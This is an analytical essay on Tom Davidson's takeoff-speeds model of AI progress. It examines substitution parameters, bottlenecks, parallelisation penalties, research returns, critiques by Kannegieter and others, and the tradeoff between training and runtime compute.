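*Takeoff speeds report* first considers the Cobb-Douglas case, where there is no ceiling. In this case, AI's contribution to the growth of software research is the share of tasks it does times the growth of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, this contribution exceeds the 25% growth in human research spending once AI does a quarter of the tasks. The threshold is about the same for hardware research and about 45% for spending on chips. Davidson guesses that bottlenecks raise the software threshold to perhaps 35%. A note beside the guess suggests that someone at Epoch check it for a rho of -0.5.

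Because of this bottleneck, further acceleration has to come mostly from automating new tasks. If a quarter of tasks are automated, rho is -0.5, and each AI task gets a hundred times as much work as each human one, a 1% increase in AI work raises output by only 0.03%, compared with 0.25% under Cobb-Douglas. Raising the automated share from 50% to 60%, by contrast, nearly doubles the ceiling on output, from 8 to 15.6.

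The ceilings make rho look more important for the length of takeoff than it probably is. Davidson compares his simulator with a toy model in which takeoff is a journey from 1 to 0 at constant speed. If the distance left equals the share of tasks people still do, and AI multiplies the speed by the factors in the table, the journey takes 1/(1+k) of its original time, where k is the exponent in the formula. An eight-year takeoff would then shrink to four years at the minimum (k = 1), 2.9 years at the maximum for a rho of -1.25, and two years at the maximum for a rho of -0.5.

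A change in rho that cuts the boost at 90% automation from 1,000 to 63 adds less than a year to takeoff, because the boosts differ enormously only when takeoff is almost over. With an exponent of 3, the first half of the journey takes 94% of the time, and the two values of rho give fairly similar boosts in that half.

This calculation leaves out diminishing returns. Davidson points out that the boost is what automation would add to a year's research if all the automation happened at once, and that faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. In the full simulator, AI shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5, between the toy model's minimum of two and maximum of four.

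### Where the best guess comes from

Davidson describes the evidence behind his choice of bottlenecks as only weakly relevant. The general form of the model has more support than the specific rho value of -0.5. *Takeoff speeds report* notes that farming became a smaller part of the economy as machines took it over, while education and health care, which are hard to automate, became a larger part. A negative rho predicts this pattern. Davidson also thinks the model could attribute a good part of the economic growth of the last 150 years to automation. But that history fits a range of negative values, not just -0.5.

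More recent work also supports the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti (2026) applied a task-based model to important sectors of the US economy and found, in preliminary figures, that machines' productivity at individual tasks grows at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. They conclude that the main benefit of automation is that it moves tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. This matches the second part of Davidson's formula, in which output keeps rising after people have left a task. But Davidson's rough figure for the growth of effective compute is 100% a year, so he applies the formula to an economy with a far wider gap between machines' and people's productivity growth than any in the historical data.

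Economists have estimated rho for labour and capital. Davidson was told that their estimates run from about -1.2 to -0.15, as he reports in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note for Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. His best guess from 2023 is inside that range, but the range is wide. With half of all tasks automated, the ceiling would be 3.6 if rho were -1.2 and about 200 if it were -0.15. The estimates also describe how far workers and machines can replace each other, which may differ from how far work on one cognitive task can replace work on another.

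### Machines and experiments

AI could eventually do all the tasks discussed so far, but the simulator also includes tasks that only capital can do. *Takeoff speeds report* sets their share at half for the whole economy and 30% for hardware research, where engineers have to test materials and chip designs. The figure for the economy is based on counting almost all pay, even in manual jobs, as pay for cognitive work. The figure for hardware comes from data on research in general, where labour accounts for 65% to 90% of the cost, depending on how one classifies some of the spending.

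Davidson considers a case in which AI automates every cognitive task and the supply of copies is unlimited, but nobody builds any more machines. He makes what he calls a wild guess that GDP would rise about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. A footnote in *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold for GDP.

If the CES formula also governs how machines combine with cognitive work, we can calculate rho from these guesses. The ceiling is the capital share raised to the power 1/rho. With a capital share of one half, a rho of -0.5 gives a ceiling of four, and a ceiling of six requires a rho of about -0.4. For hardware research, a ceiling of 100 requires a rho of about -0.26, and a rho of -0.5 would give a ceiling of only 11. The hundredfold guess therefore implies a much weaker bottleneck from laboratory equipment than the one Davidson assumes between cognitive tasks.

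He based this on an intuition that billions of copies of the best minds, running at a hundred times human speed, could accelerate research a great deal, while GDP would depend much more on physical infrastructure, since thinking can't replace, for example, the materials in a house.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, also use a CES function to separate a physical sector from an intelligence sector. They criticise both economists who treat AI as one more kind of capital and forecasts that apply AI's scaling laws to the whole economy. They argue that physical capital and labour can't grow at the speed of computing, as AI can. Davidson's model already makes this distinction, so their argument supports its structure but doesn't settle how high the ceilings should be.

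The GDP ceiling probably matters less for takeoff than the hardware ceiling, because GDP affects AI in the simulator mainly through spending on chips. Both ceilings apply only to a fixed stock of machines, and they rise as companies build more.

Davidson's documents are inconsistent about how the simulator handles the equivalent bottleneck in software research, the compute for experiments. According to one footnote in *Takeoff speeds report*, the simulation leaves out bottlenecks from experiments, but another passage gives physical compute a constant fraction of the tasks. Davidson's later summary matches the second version. In the simulator, at least, the supply of chips keeps growing during takeoff, and the maximum speed of software research rises in proportion to the compute for experiments.

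### Would automation raise GDP as much as the formula predicts?

Kannegieter thinks Davidson expects too much economic growth from automation and suggests that a predicted doubling of output might turn out to be only a 50% increase. He gives three main reasons.

He argues first that companies will adopt AI that is worse than the workers it replaces, as long as it is cheap enough. In his example, a bank pays a trader $100,000 a year and the trader brings in $150,000. A trading program would bring in only $140,000, but without a salary to pay, the bank's profit would rise from $50,000 to $140,000, so it should switch.

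The example shows that adoption doesn't prove equal ability, but it doesn't show that the economy gains little. The bank produces $10,000 less, but the trader is now free to do something else. If another employer finds it worth paying the trader $100,000, the economy probably comes out about $90,000 ahead. It loses only if the trader can't find useful work, so this objection depends largely on Kannegieter's separate argument about displaced workers.

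The production function also sets a stricter test for full automation than the bank does. *Takeoff speeds report* says that if people write a billion emails a day, AI has fully automated the task only when it can write more than a billion similarly productive emails a day. This threshold rises as people move into the remaining tasks, because AI must keep up with the larger amount of work that each of those tasks now gets.

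The minimum in the formula depends heavily on how far automated tasks can make up for those people still do. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks and only matches what the departing workers used to produce. With rho at -0.5, output rises by 37% instead of doubling. If each program does 93% as much as the worker it replaced, as the one at the bank did, output rises by 32%. But copies are cheap, and running a little over two for each departing worker would double output, provided that the extra copies are as useful as the first. That is plausible for answering customers' questions but less so for trading, where the copies would compete for the same opportunities.

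Cheap substitutes could also lengthen takeoff in a way the formula doesn't capture. Kannegieter expects mediocre AI to be good enough for much paralegal work and customer service, while jobs where mistakes can be fatal won't be automated until AI is at least as good as people. AI would then reach the 20% mark early without reaching the 100% mark any sooner.

His second reason is that automated work loses value. Abundant AI labour lowers the price of whatever it produces, while wages rise in jobs that have not become more productive, because employers there have to compete for workers. Economists call this rise the Baumol effect.

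The model's production function already accounts for the falling value of automated work. In a discussion on the EA Forum, Davidson explained that once AI automates a task, its output grows so much that it becomes less important to total production, and the tasks with low output become the bottlenecks. He used the example of AI increasing the number of therapists a hundredfold. If therapy were 1% of all tasks, the formula with a rho of -0.5 would give an increase in total output of less than 2%, and therapy's share of the economy would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Reducing the model's GDP figures to reflect this falling value would therefore count the same effect twice.

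Kannegieter adds that automation moves income from workers to owners, who spend a smaller share of it. The production function leaves out this effect because it describes what an economy can produce, on the assumption that someone will buy it. It is unclear whether weaker consumer spending would slow AI down, since the money owners save could pay for data centres.

Displaced workers are the most serious of the three problems, because the simulator assumes that they are immediately as productive in their new tasks as anyone else. Kannegieter cites an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that each additional robot per thousand US workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points. He also cites research showing that many telephone operators who lost their jobs to automatic exchanges were in worse-paid work a decade later.

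If nobody who loses a task to AI does anything else useful, the 1 disappears from the formula's exponent. With half of all tasks automated and rho at -0.5, the minimum increase then falls from a doubling to nothing, and the maximum falls from eightfold to fourfold. If half of the displaced workers find equally productive work, the range is 1.5-fold to sixfold. Kannegieter's figure of 1.5 therefore corresponds to an economy in which half of the people AI displaces contribute nothing and AI does only the minimum.

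Davidson accepts that instant reallocation is unrealistic and that correcting this assumption would make the model forecast a later date for AGI. He thinks the assumption matters most if AI takes over whole jobs, because if AI takes over parts of many jobs, people can spend more time on the rest of their work.

Even a large reduction in GDP growth would have a limited effect on AI progress in the simulator. Kannegieter applies his lower GDP figures to software research because Davidson uses the same reasoning for both, but the simulator calculates the two separately. Davidson directly sets how fast the number of people in software research grows, regardless of GDP. After Davidson responded to the review, Kannegieter agreed that AI investment could also rise without GDP growth if it took a larger share of GDP.

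### Tasks that do not exist yet

Automation tends to create new kinds of work, which the simulator's list of 2020 tasks leaves out. If AI can't do this new work, it could do every task on the list without having automated the whole economy.

Davidson suggests two adjustments for anyone who expects many such new tasks. One is to lower rho, so that automated tasks lose importance faster. The other is to include the new tasks when estimating the AGI training requirement. He justifies this in *Takeoff speeds report* by arguing that the model already lets unautomated tasks grow in importance. He treats a new task as a new use for an old task that AI couldn't do.

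The critic who read the source code finds this unconvincing. If new tasks are included, the training requirement depends on when AGI arrives, because a later date leaves more time for new work to appear. Choosing the input would therefore require already knowing roughly when AGI will arrive, which is what the simulator is meant to predict. The critic compares this to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that relationships found under one set of conditions may fail when conditions change. Here the relationships would also have to hold when the meaning of the inputs changes. The simulator has so many interacting parts that it is difficult to check whether the reinterpreted inputs are still consistent with one another.

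Lowering rho is a poor substitute for adding tasks, because the two can give the same ceiling at one level of automation and very different ceilings at another. Suppose new work adds 25 tasks that AI can't do to an original list of 100. When AI can do 50 of the original tasks, it does 40% of the new total, and the ceiling at a rho of -0.5 is 4.6 instead of 8. Lowering rho to about -0.83 on the original list also gives 4.6. But when AI can do 90 of the original tasks, the ceiling is 46 with the new tasks and 163 with the lower rho on the original list.

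The two cases differ most once AI can do all 100 original tasks. In the economy with new tasks, people still do a fifth of the work, and output can rise at most 125 times. With only the original tasks, people have none left to do, so the bottleneck between cognitive tasks disappears at any value of rho. Changing rho can slow the approach to full automation, but only a higher training requirement can postpone it, and the critic says we can't set that requirement in advance.

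The critic concludes that people who expect new tasks of this kind should stop using the model. That seems too strong for forecasts that AGI will come soon. The critic accepts that if AGI comes soon and takeoff is fast, the requirement with new tasks would probably be close to the original one, because new occupations would have little time to develop. The objection does more damage to forecasts of late AGI or slow takeoff, where new work could make up much of what remains to automate.

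### Can research speed up without more compute?

The debate since 2023 has focused on software research, and on a harder case than the one in the simulator: AI automates AI research completely, but the supply of chips stays fixed. A software intelligence explosion would then require AI to improve its own algorithms faster and faster with the same hardware. Epoch objected that research also needs experiments, which require compute. It cited Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval's estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to a rho of about -0.4. If AI research were similar, Epoch argued, the explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

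Forethought's note expresses this argument as a CES function with two inputs, compute and cognitive labour, each weighted one half. The results below are multiples of today's pace of software progress, with compute held fixed.

| Cognitive labour | rho = -0.5 | rho = -0.4 | rho = -0.2 | rho = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times today's | 3.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.8 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
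| 100,000 times | 4.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

With Epoch's figure, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by a factor of less than six. Davidson considers any limit below 10 implausible and doubts limits below 30, which would put rho somewhere between -0.2 and 0. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping failures early and optimising every piece of software they use. A washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. This is informed judgment rather than a measurement of rho, and Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low limit.

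He also gives reasons to distrust the economic estimates. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of having more workers, but AIs doing research would also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

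Estimates over longer periods also tend to give higher values of rho. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that businesses eventually find new methods that suit whatever they have in abundance. People might take decades to reorganise research around abundant cheap labour, but Davidson thinks fast AI might do it in days or weeks, so the long-run figure would apply almost immediately. That depends on the reorganisation itself needing little experimentation.

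The argument that most changes the calculation is that more efficient algorithms let a lab run more research experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm needs half the compute to reach a given level of ability, the lab can run twice as many experiments at that level. The number of experiments can therefore grow as the software improves, so a fixed supply of chips does not imply a fixed limit on research progress.

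A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% as much compute as the largest run. A lab with ten times the compute of its largest run can then do 1,000 of these experiments, and better algorithms don't change that number if the largest run stays the same size. Forethought replies that the largest runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This counts against the idea that the number of such experiments alone determines the rate of progress. But the number of researchers grew over the same period, and their extra work could have partly offset the effect of having fewer experiments.

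The table also depends on the equal weights, which get less attention than rho. The ceiling is the weight on compute raised to the power 1/rho. With rho at -0.4, lowering that weight from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from about 6 to 20, and raising it to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 2.4. The weight reflects whether today's labs are shorter of researchers or of compute. A lab with huge data centres and very few researchers would gain far more from extra labour than the table shows. Even if an estimate of rho from another industry is right for AI research, it can't give a speed limit without the weight.

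Davidson concludes that there is a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He thinks the exact value of rho, within his preferred range, matters little until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems optimistic, because at 1,000 times today's labour, progress is already three times as fast with a rho of 0 as with a rho of -0.2.

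His preferred range can't be applied directly to the -0.5 in the 2023 simulator. The newer range describes how easily labour substitutes for compute, while the -0.5 describes how easily cognitive tasks substitute for one another before AI can do all of them. Abundant AI labour might make up for a shortage of compute fairly easily, but the tasks that only people can do could still limit progress.

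## The penalty for research done in parallel

Research effort rises when AI takes over research tasks, but doubling the effort in a year may not double the progress. Two teams can pursue the same idea without knowing it, and extra people are little help with a step that has to wait for another to finish. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. The Full Takeoff Model represents it with the parallelisation penalty, lambda.

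The simulator raises each year's research effort to the power lambda, then adds the result to the total of past research:

effective effort = effort^lambda

If lambda is 1, there is no penalty.

| Increase in a year's effort | Counts as, lambda = 0.7 | lambda = 0.2 | lambda = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| 10 times | 5.0 | 1.58 | 1.26 |
| 100 times | 25 | 2.5 | 1.58 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

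The penalty grows with the number of researchers working at the same time. A hundred researchers working for one year put in as many hours as ten working for ten years, but the smaller team gets about twice as much done if lambda is 0.7, and about eight times as much if it is 0.1.

A separate input, research returns or r, describes how progress gets harder over the years as researchers use up the easier ideas. It is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of all the research ever done on it. *Takeoff speeds report* gives an equivalent definition, in which each doubling of the technology takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. That is 14% more research each time if r is 5.2, and 74% more if r is 1.25. Davidson quotes an average r of about one third for the whole economy, which means each doubling takes eight times as much research as the last.

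### Where the values of r come from

Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. For hardware, he compares FLOP per dollar with inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research.

| Period | r | Yearly growth of FLOP per dollar | Yearly growth of cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
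| Both periods together | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson uses the figure in the last row, 5.2, because AI runs on graphics chips. The figure depends on what one counts as relevant research. Davidson includes the whole semiconductor industry, but he thinks spending on AI chip design alone has probably grown faster, which would make r lower.

The software estimate rests on much less evidence. OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which is efficiency growth of 52% a year. For research effort, Davidson uses a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu that counts people who published machine-learning papers and adjusts for salaries in their countries. After correcting for inflation, Davidson finds that research effort in computer vision grew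 20% a year. Dividing 52 by 20 gives about 2.5.

He then halves this to 1.25, as Cotra had halved the rate of software progress in Bio Anchors. Researchers working on ImageNet can see immediately whether a change has helped, which they can't do for an AI that nobody has built yet. People also tend to measure progress in the areas where it is fastest. But some new algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so ImageNet could understate progress towards AGI.

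The effort figure is at least as doubtful as the halving. In Besiroglu's data, effort grew by 36% a year in language processing and 42% in research on graphs (networks of linked items). If Davidson had divided by 36 instead of 20, he would have got an r of 1.4 before any halving. But he suspects that all these growth rates are too high, since the number of distinct authors may grow faster than the number of full-time researchers. He also divides by the growth of yearly effort, although the model uses cumulative effort, which had probably grown more slowly. Correcting either problem would raise r. In his random runs, he allows for this by using a range of 0.8 to 5 for r. He estimates that an r of 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years and make takeoff faster.

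In the simulator, each value of r falls by a constant amount with every tenfold improvement and reaches zero at the physical limits of the technology. For example, if hardware has an r of 2 when it is six orders of magnitude from its limit, it will have an r of 1 when it is three orders away.

### When software progress can sustain itself

The value of r matters most once AI does all the software research, because better software then means more AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose 1,000 AIs take a year to double the total amount of software research ever done. If r is 1.25, software efficiency has risen by a factor of 2^1.25, so the same chips can run about 2,400 AIs. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but 2.4 times as many researchers finish it in ten months. The one after that takes about eight and a half months. If r is 0.8, there would be about 1,740 AIs after the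 first year, and the second doubling would take 14 months.

The software intelligence explosion described earlier can continue as long as r stays above 1. Davidson called this a software singularity in 2023. It need not be abrupt, since each doubling may take only slightly less time than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows down unless the supply of chips grows.

The parallelisation penalty makes the test harder to pass, because 2,400 AIs no longer do 2.4 times as much useful research as 1,000. The condition becomes

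r × lambda > 1

and a shortage of compute for experiments would raise the bar further. With the best guesses of 1.25 and 0.7, the product is 0.875, and each doubling of research takes about 9% longer than the one before. It would seem to follow that the simulator's own inputs rule out a software singularity. Davidson doesn't accept this, for a reason that also affects the main argument for a heavier penalty.

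### Kannegieter's case for a heavier penalty

Kannegieter thinks a lambda of 0.7 is much too high. The playground cites Besiroglu's dissertation as a source for lambda, but by Kannegieter's account Besiroglu's own estimates run from 0.02 to 0.13. Besiroglu contrasts these with a figure of about 0.2 from *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), which pooled earlier estimates because they varied too much to show how large the effect is. At 0.7, doubling the number of researchers increases a year's progress by 62%. The increase is 15% at 0.2, and between 1% and 9% in Besiroglu's range.

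Some of Besiroglu's result could come from how he measured effort. If the number of authors grew twice as fast as real research effort, the true lambda would be about twice his estimate. Even then, lambda would be no higher than 0.26.

Kannegieter adds that AI research is likely to be especially wasteful. Hype attracts investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones. Rival companies develop the same product separately, and so do the United States and China, which both treat AI as a matter of national security.

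These are reasons to expect waste, but lambda depends on whether the wasted share of effort grows as the field does. If three companies do exactly the same research, two thirds of it is wasted. If all three double their staff and still do the same research as one another, useful research doubles too, so lambda is 1. With a lambda of 0.1, ten times the effort produces only 1.26 times the useful work, so about 97% of the added effort is wasted. With a lambda of 0.7, about 55% is wasted.

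The argument about investors fits this requirement best, because a boom plausibly attracts less knowledgeable investors as it grows. Duplication between companies fits if the field expands by adding new companies that copy the old ones, but much less well if it expands inside existing companies. Rivalry between two countries could waste up to half of the research, but the wasted share needn't rise as both spend more.

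Kannegieter got his five-year delay, from 2040 to 2045, by changing lambda from 0.7 to 0.1 in the playground and leaving every other parameter at its best-guess value.

### The replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster whose settings appeared earlier, tried the same change with other inputs. In the exchange *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, he reported a delay of two years on the playground's aggressive settings and three on his own. He called his objection a quibble and suggested saying "a few years" instead of five. Kannegieter agreed that the five-year delay applies only to the best-guess settings and pointed out that the aggressive ones reach full automation in 2027, leaving less time for the penalty to have an effect. On the conservative settings, the delay is longer than five years.

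Lambda is at least as important for people who expect AGI soon, even though the delay to their forecasts is shorter. At the end of 2023, a two-year delay to a forecast of 2027 lengthened the wait by more than half, while a five-year delay to a forecast of 2040 lengthened it by less than a third.

Kokotajlo also objected that duplication, secrecy and ignorant investors are normal in research, and that Kannegieter had not shown AI to be worse than other fields. Kannegieter agreed that a comparison would strengthen the argument, but still expected extra duplication in technologies that are very lucrative or important for national security, and more naive investors in a boom. Kokotajlo conceded the point about investors, since there may be more hype around AI just before AGI than there has ever been around anything. He doubted that this would change the forecast much, and said he would see a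 large change as a reason to distrust the model.

In his reply to the review, Davidson seems to have pointed to the talent entering the field, and Kannegieter agreed that new researchers help offset diminishing returns. But this does little to answer the objection, because if lambda is 0.1, doubling the number of talented researchers speeds up progress by only 7%.

Kokotajlo also questioned why the penalty should apply when AI speeds up existing researchers. Suppose AI takes over the coding, which is half of the research cycle, and the same researchers now work twice as fast. No more people are working in parallel than before. Another commenter made a similar point about giving each researcher a brilliant assistant, and added that AI copies can share what they learn almost instantly, which makes them more like one giant researcher than a crowd. Kannegieter replied that this might ease communication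 inside a company, but that Microsoft and Google would not merge their AIs and would keep duplicating each other's work.

Kannegieter is probably right about rival companies, but Kokotajlo's point about speed still holds. If everyone in a field works twice as fast, they do two years of research in one. They duplicate the same work they would have duplicated over two years, so the field still makes two years of progress. Under the formula, this would be only 1.62 years of progress at a lambda of 0.7, and 1.07 at 0.1.

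Davidson partly allows for this. He takes seriously the possibility that AGI could think 1,000 times as fast as a person, and in a footnote in *Takeoff speeds report* he compares that speed with having 1,000 times as many researchers. The speed is worth more by a factor of 1000^(1 - lambda), which is ten at his best guess of two thirds for lambda. He multiplies this by three because AI doesn't sleep or take time off, and by two for better motivation, so each AGI counts as 60 people in research.

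This allowance should change with lambda. At 0.1, the same formula gives a factor of about 500, because thinking quickly is more valuable when it is harder to work in parallel. Davidson builds the factor of ten into a separate input, the compute needed to run an AGI. Lowering lambda to 0.1 and changing nothing else therefore increases the penalty for using more researchers without increasing the allowance for faster thinking.

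### Changing lambda without changing r

There is a more basic problem with changing lambda alone. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the model gives

growth of technology = r × lambda × growth of effort

Historical data give the growth rates on both sides, from which we can calculate the product of r and lambda but not either number separately. Davidson assumed a lambda of 1 when he estimated r, and he points out that anyone who assumes a lower lambda has to raise r to compensate. On this view, the 2.5 from the ImageNet data is the value of r × lambda, not of r alone. Halving it gives 1.25, which is still above the threshold for a software singularity.

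The table applies this to software, with research effort growing at 20% a year.

| Inputs | r × lambda | Yearly growth of software efficiency | Accelerates on fixed chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's estimate: lambda 1, r 1.25 | 1.25 | 25% | Yes |
| Best guesses: lambda 0.7, r 1.25 | 0.875 | 17.5% | No |
| Lambda lowered alone: 0.1, r 1.25 | 0.125 | 2.5% | No |
| Lambda 0.7, r refitted to 1.79 | 1.25 | 25% | Yes |
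| Lambda 0.1, r refitted to 12.5 | 1.25 | 25% | Yes |

The third row is inconsistent with past progress. At 2.5% a year, software efficiency would double every 28 years, but on ImageNet it doubled every 16 months. With an r of 5.2 and a lambda of 0.1, hardware progress would also have been too slow: FLOP per dollar would have grown by less than 3% a year since 2006, whereas for graphics chips it grew by 28% a year.

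The playground almost certainly does not adjust r when someone changes lambda. According to its description of the penalty, the simulator raises research output to the power lambda before adding it to the cumulative total, with no mention of an adjustment to r. Epoch's published instructions for the code describe tests that change one input and hold the others at their best guesses. Kannegieter says he used the presets to isolate a single variable. Much of his five-year delay therefore probably comes from slowing ordinary research progress in the years before takeoff to a rate far below anything on record.

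The second row has a milder version of the same fault. If the simulator uses 1.25 and 0.7 unadjusted, it makes software improve more slowly than Davidson's reading of the evidence implies. Correcting that would make AGI arrive earlier, which is the opposite of what Kannegieter argues.

Someone who wants to test a different lambda in the playground can keep the default trend by refitting r by hand, multiplying both values of r by 0.7 and dividing by the new lambda. For a lambda of 0.1, this gives about 8.8 for software and 36 for hardware. The code also lets users correlate inputs in the random runs, so they could make low values of lambda tend to come with high values of r.

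### What refitting does not fix

Refitting preserves the match to the historical trend, but takeoff departs from that trend. If AI suddenly increases research effort tenfold, progress at first becomes five times as fast with a lambda of 0.7 and 1.26 times as fast with a lambda of 0.1, whatever the value of r.

Davidson acknowledges this in an appendix and calls it a significant caveat. A heavier penalty lengthens the lag between faster growth in research effort and faster progress, which slows takeoff. In the earlier example, where growth in hardware spending jumps from 5% to 17% a year, hardware progress takes about eight years to double its pace if lambda is 1. This lag is inversely proportional to lambda, so even after refitting it is about 11 years at 0.7 and 80 years at 0.1.

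AI can increase research effort much faster than 17% a year, so the lag in software is shorter. Suppose effort has been growing at 20% a year and automation raises this to 100%. The pace of software progress then doubles after about a year and a half at a lambda of 0.7, but only after ten years at 0.1, which is much longer than a three-year takeoff. Once r is refitted, a heavier penalty has little effect on the number of years before AI starts to help with research, and mostly affects takeoff itself. The penalty is therefore a better argument for a longer takeoff than for a later arrival of AGI, which Kannegieter used it to support.

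Even this depends on whether AI adds to research through numbers or through speed. *Takeoff speeds report* includes a rough calculation of how quickly software would double just after AGI arrives. About 20,000 people do high-quality software research, and software efficiency doubles every two years. Davidson supposes that doubling it will take 100 times as much work by the time of AGI. If human effort had kept pace, there would be two million researchers by then, still doubling software every two years. A hundred million AGIs would be 50 times as many, and with no parallelisation penalty they would need only two weeks. (Davidson rounds this up to about a month.)

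The penalty divides the two years by 50^lambda. The same chips could instead run 100,000 AGIs at 1,000 times human speed. They would be fewer than the researchers in the human workforce, but each would do 1,000 years of human work in a year.

| How the AGIs run | Time to double software, lambda = 0.7 | lambda = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million at human speed | 7 weeks | 16 months |
| 100,000 at 1,000 times human speed | 6 days | 1 day |

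The heavier penalty makes progress *faster* when the AGIs are fast. If crowding holds research back, the ideal workforce is a small number of very quick researchers. The second row is an extreme case because it assumes that experiments also finish 1,000 times sooner, and a researcher who thinks faster doesn't make a training run shorter. The truth probably lies between the rows. But someone who argues for a very low lambda also has to explain why AI companies would respond by running many slow copies.

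### Later estimates

Economists who study research in general have found a pattern that looks a lot like the one in the refitted rows. In the survey *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho describe two meta-analyses. The one by Sequeira and Neves found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs, which means a low lambda. The other found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows, which means a high r. Kannegieter used only the first result. Using both would lower lambda and raise r, as Davidson's footnote requires.

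It is hard to do better than this, because effort in most fields grows fairly steadily. If effort grows by 20% every year, a lambda of 0.7 with an r of 1.79 predicts the same history as a lambda of 0.1 with an r of 12.5. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where effort suddenly jumped or fell. They also need to decide what to count. As *Estimating Idea Production* explains, some studies measure inputs in dollars and others in full-time researchers, and a common measure of output is the number of patents, which is very different from the efficiency of an AI algorithm.

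In later debates about automated AI research, people have mostly kept the exponent and argued about its size. One modeller chose 0.4 as about the harshest penalty he had heard of, which is well below Davidson's 0.7 but far above Besiroglu's range. If the trend stays fixed and lambda is 0.4, the 100 million AGIs in the example above, working at human speed, would take about five months to double software efficiency.

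In some newer models, the condition for self-sustaining progress is lambda / beta > 1, where beta measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Since beta is 1/r, this is the same test as Davidson's. The notations are easy to confuse because some writers use r for the whole ratio. An r of 1.2 in that sense already includes the parallelisation penalty and passes the test, but the same value in the playground fails if lambda is below 0.83.

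The disagreement has not narrowed much. According to *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, which analyses automated research on a fixed supply of chips, nobody can yet measure the most important unknown in such a model, and it has no historical analogues. The essay attributes much of the disagreement between Erdil and Besiroglu and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to their different intuitions about this number. All the historical estimates come from human researchers, whose speed and ability hardly change from one decade to the next. These estimates can show what happens when a field hires more people, but a formula fitted to them has to treat an AI that is faster or cleverer than any person as if it were simply more people.

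## Trading training compute for runtime compute

In the model as described so far, the only way to get a more capable AI is to train it with more effective compute. Developers can also trade training compute for runtime compute by training a weaker AI and using more compute to run it, so that it thinks for longer or makes more attempts.

Davidson's evidence for this trade came from before 2023. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best one raised a model's scores as much as making it 30 times larger. Andy Jones (2021) found that in board games, a program with less training can match a better-trained one by searching through more moves before it plays. Davidson concluded that longer thinking often has the same effect as several orders of magnitude more training.

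The tradeoff in the maths result is even more favourable than it sounds. Training the larger model took 30 times as much compute as training the smaller one if both used the same amount of data, and 900 times as much if the data grew in proportion to the model. One attempt by the larger model uses about 30 times as much compute as one by the smaller model, so the smaller model's 100 attempts use only about 3.3 times as much runtime compute as the larger model's single attempt, plus whatever is needed to judge the solutions.

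Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, draws on Jones and later work at Epoch for the rule of thumb that ten times as much runtime compute often helps as much as three to ten times as much training compute. By that rule, a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs 10 to 100 times as much runtime compute to make up for it.

### Ten trillion AGIs

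Developers of AGI could accept even a poor exchange rate because, by Davidson's best guesses, they would have far more runtime compute than they need. The figure of ten trillion copies mentioned earlier is based on a training run of 1e36 FLOP over about four months, or 1e7 seconds. That run requires hardware capable of 1e29 FLOP per second, which could run 1e13 AGIs at 1e16 FLOP per second each, or more than a thousand for every person alive.

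The figures for training compute and runtime compute are both based on 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms don't change the answer as long as they improve training and running equally.

With these values, the number of copies is the training requirement divided by 1e23. This may explain why Davidson gives such different numbers elsewhere. *Takeoff speeds report* mentions tens of billions of AGIs in one passage, which corresponds to a training requirement of a few times 1e33, and about 10 million in another, which corresponds to 1e30.

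The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, and only tens of thousands of people do software research for the most advanced AI, so nearly all of the ten trillion copies would be surplus. Davidson's example shows how a developer could use this surplus compute before training an AGI. Suppose the largest training run is 1e34 FLOP, 100 times too small to produce AGI. The hardware used for that run could run 100 billion AGIs, but the developer only has a weaker AI. If running the weaker AI 100 times as long on each task makes up for 100 times less training, the hardware can do the work of a billion AGIs.

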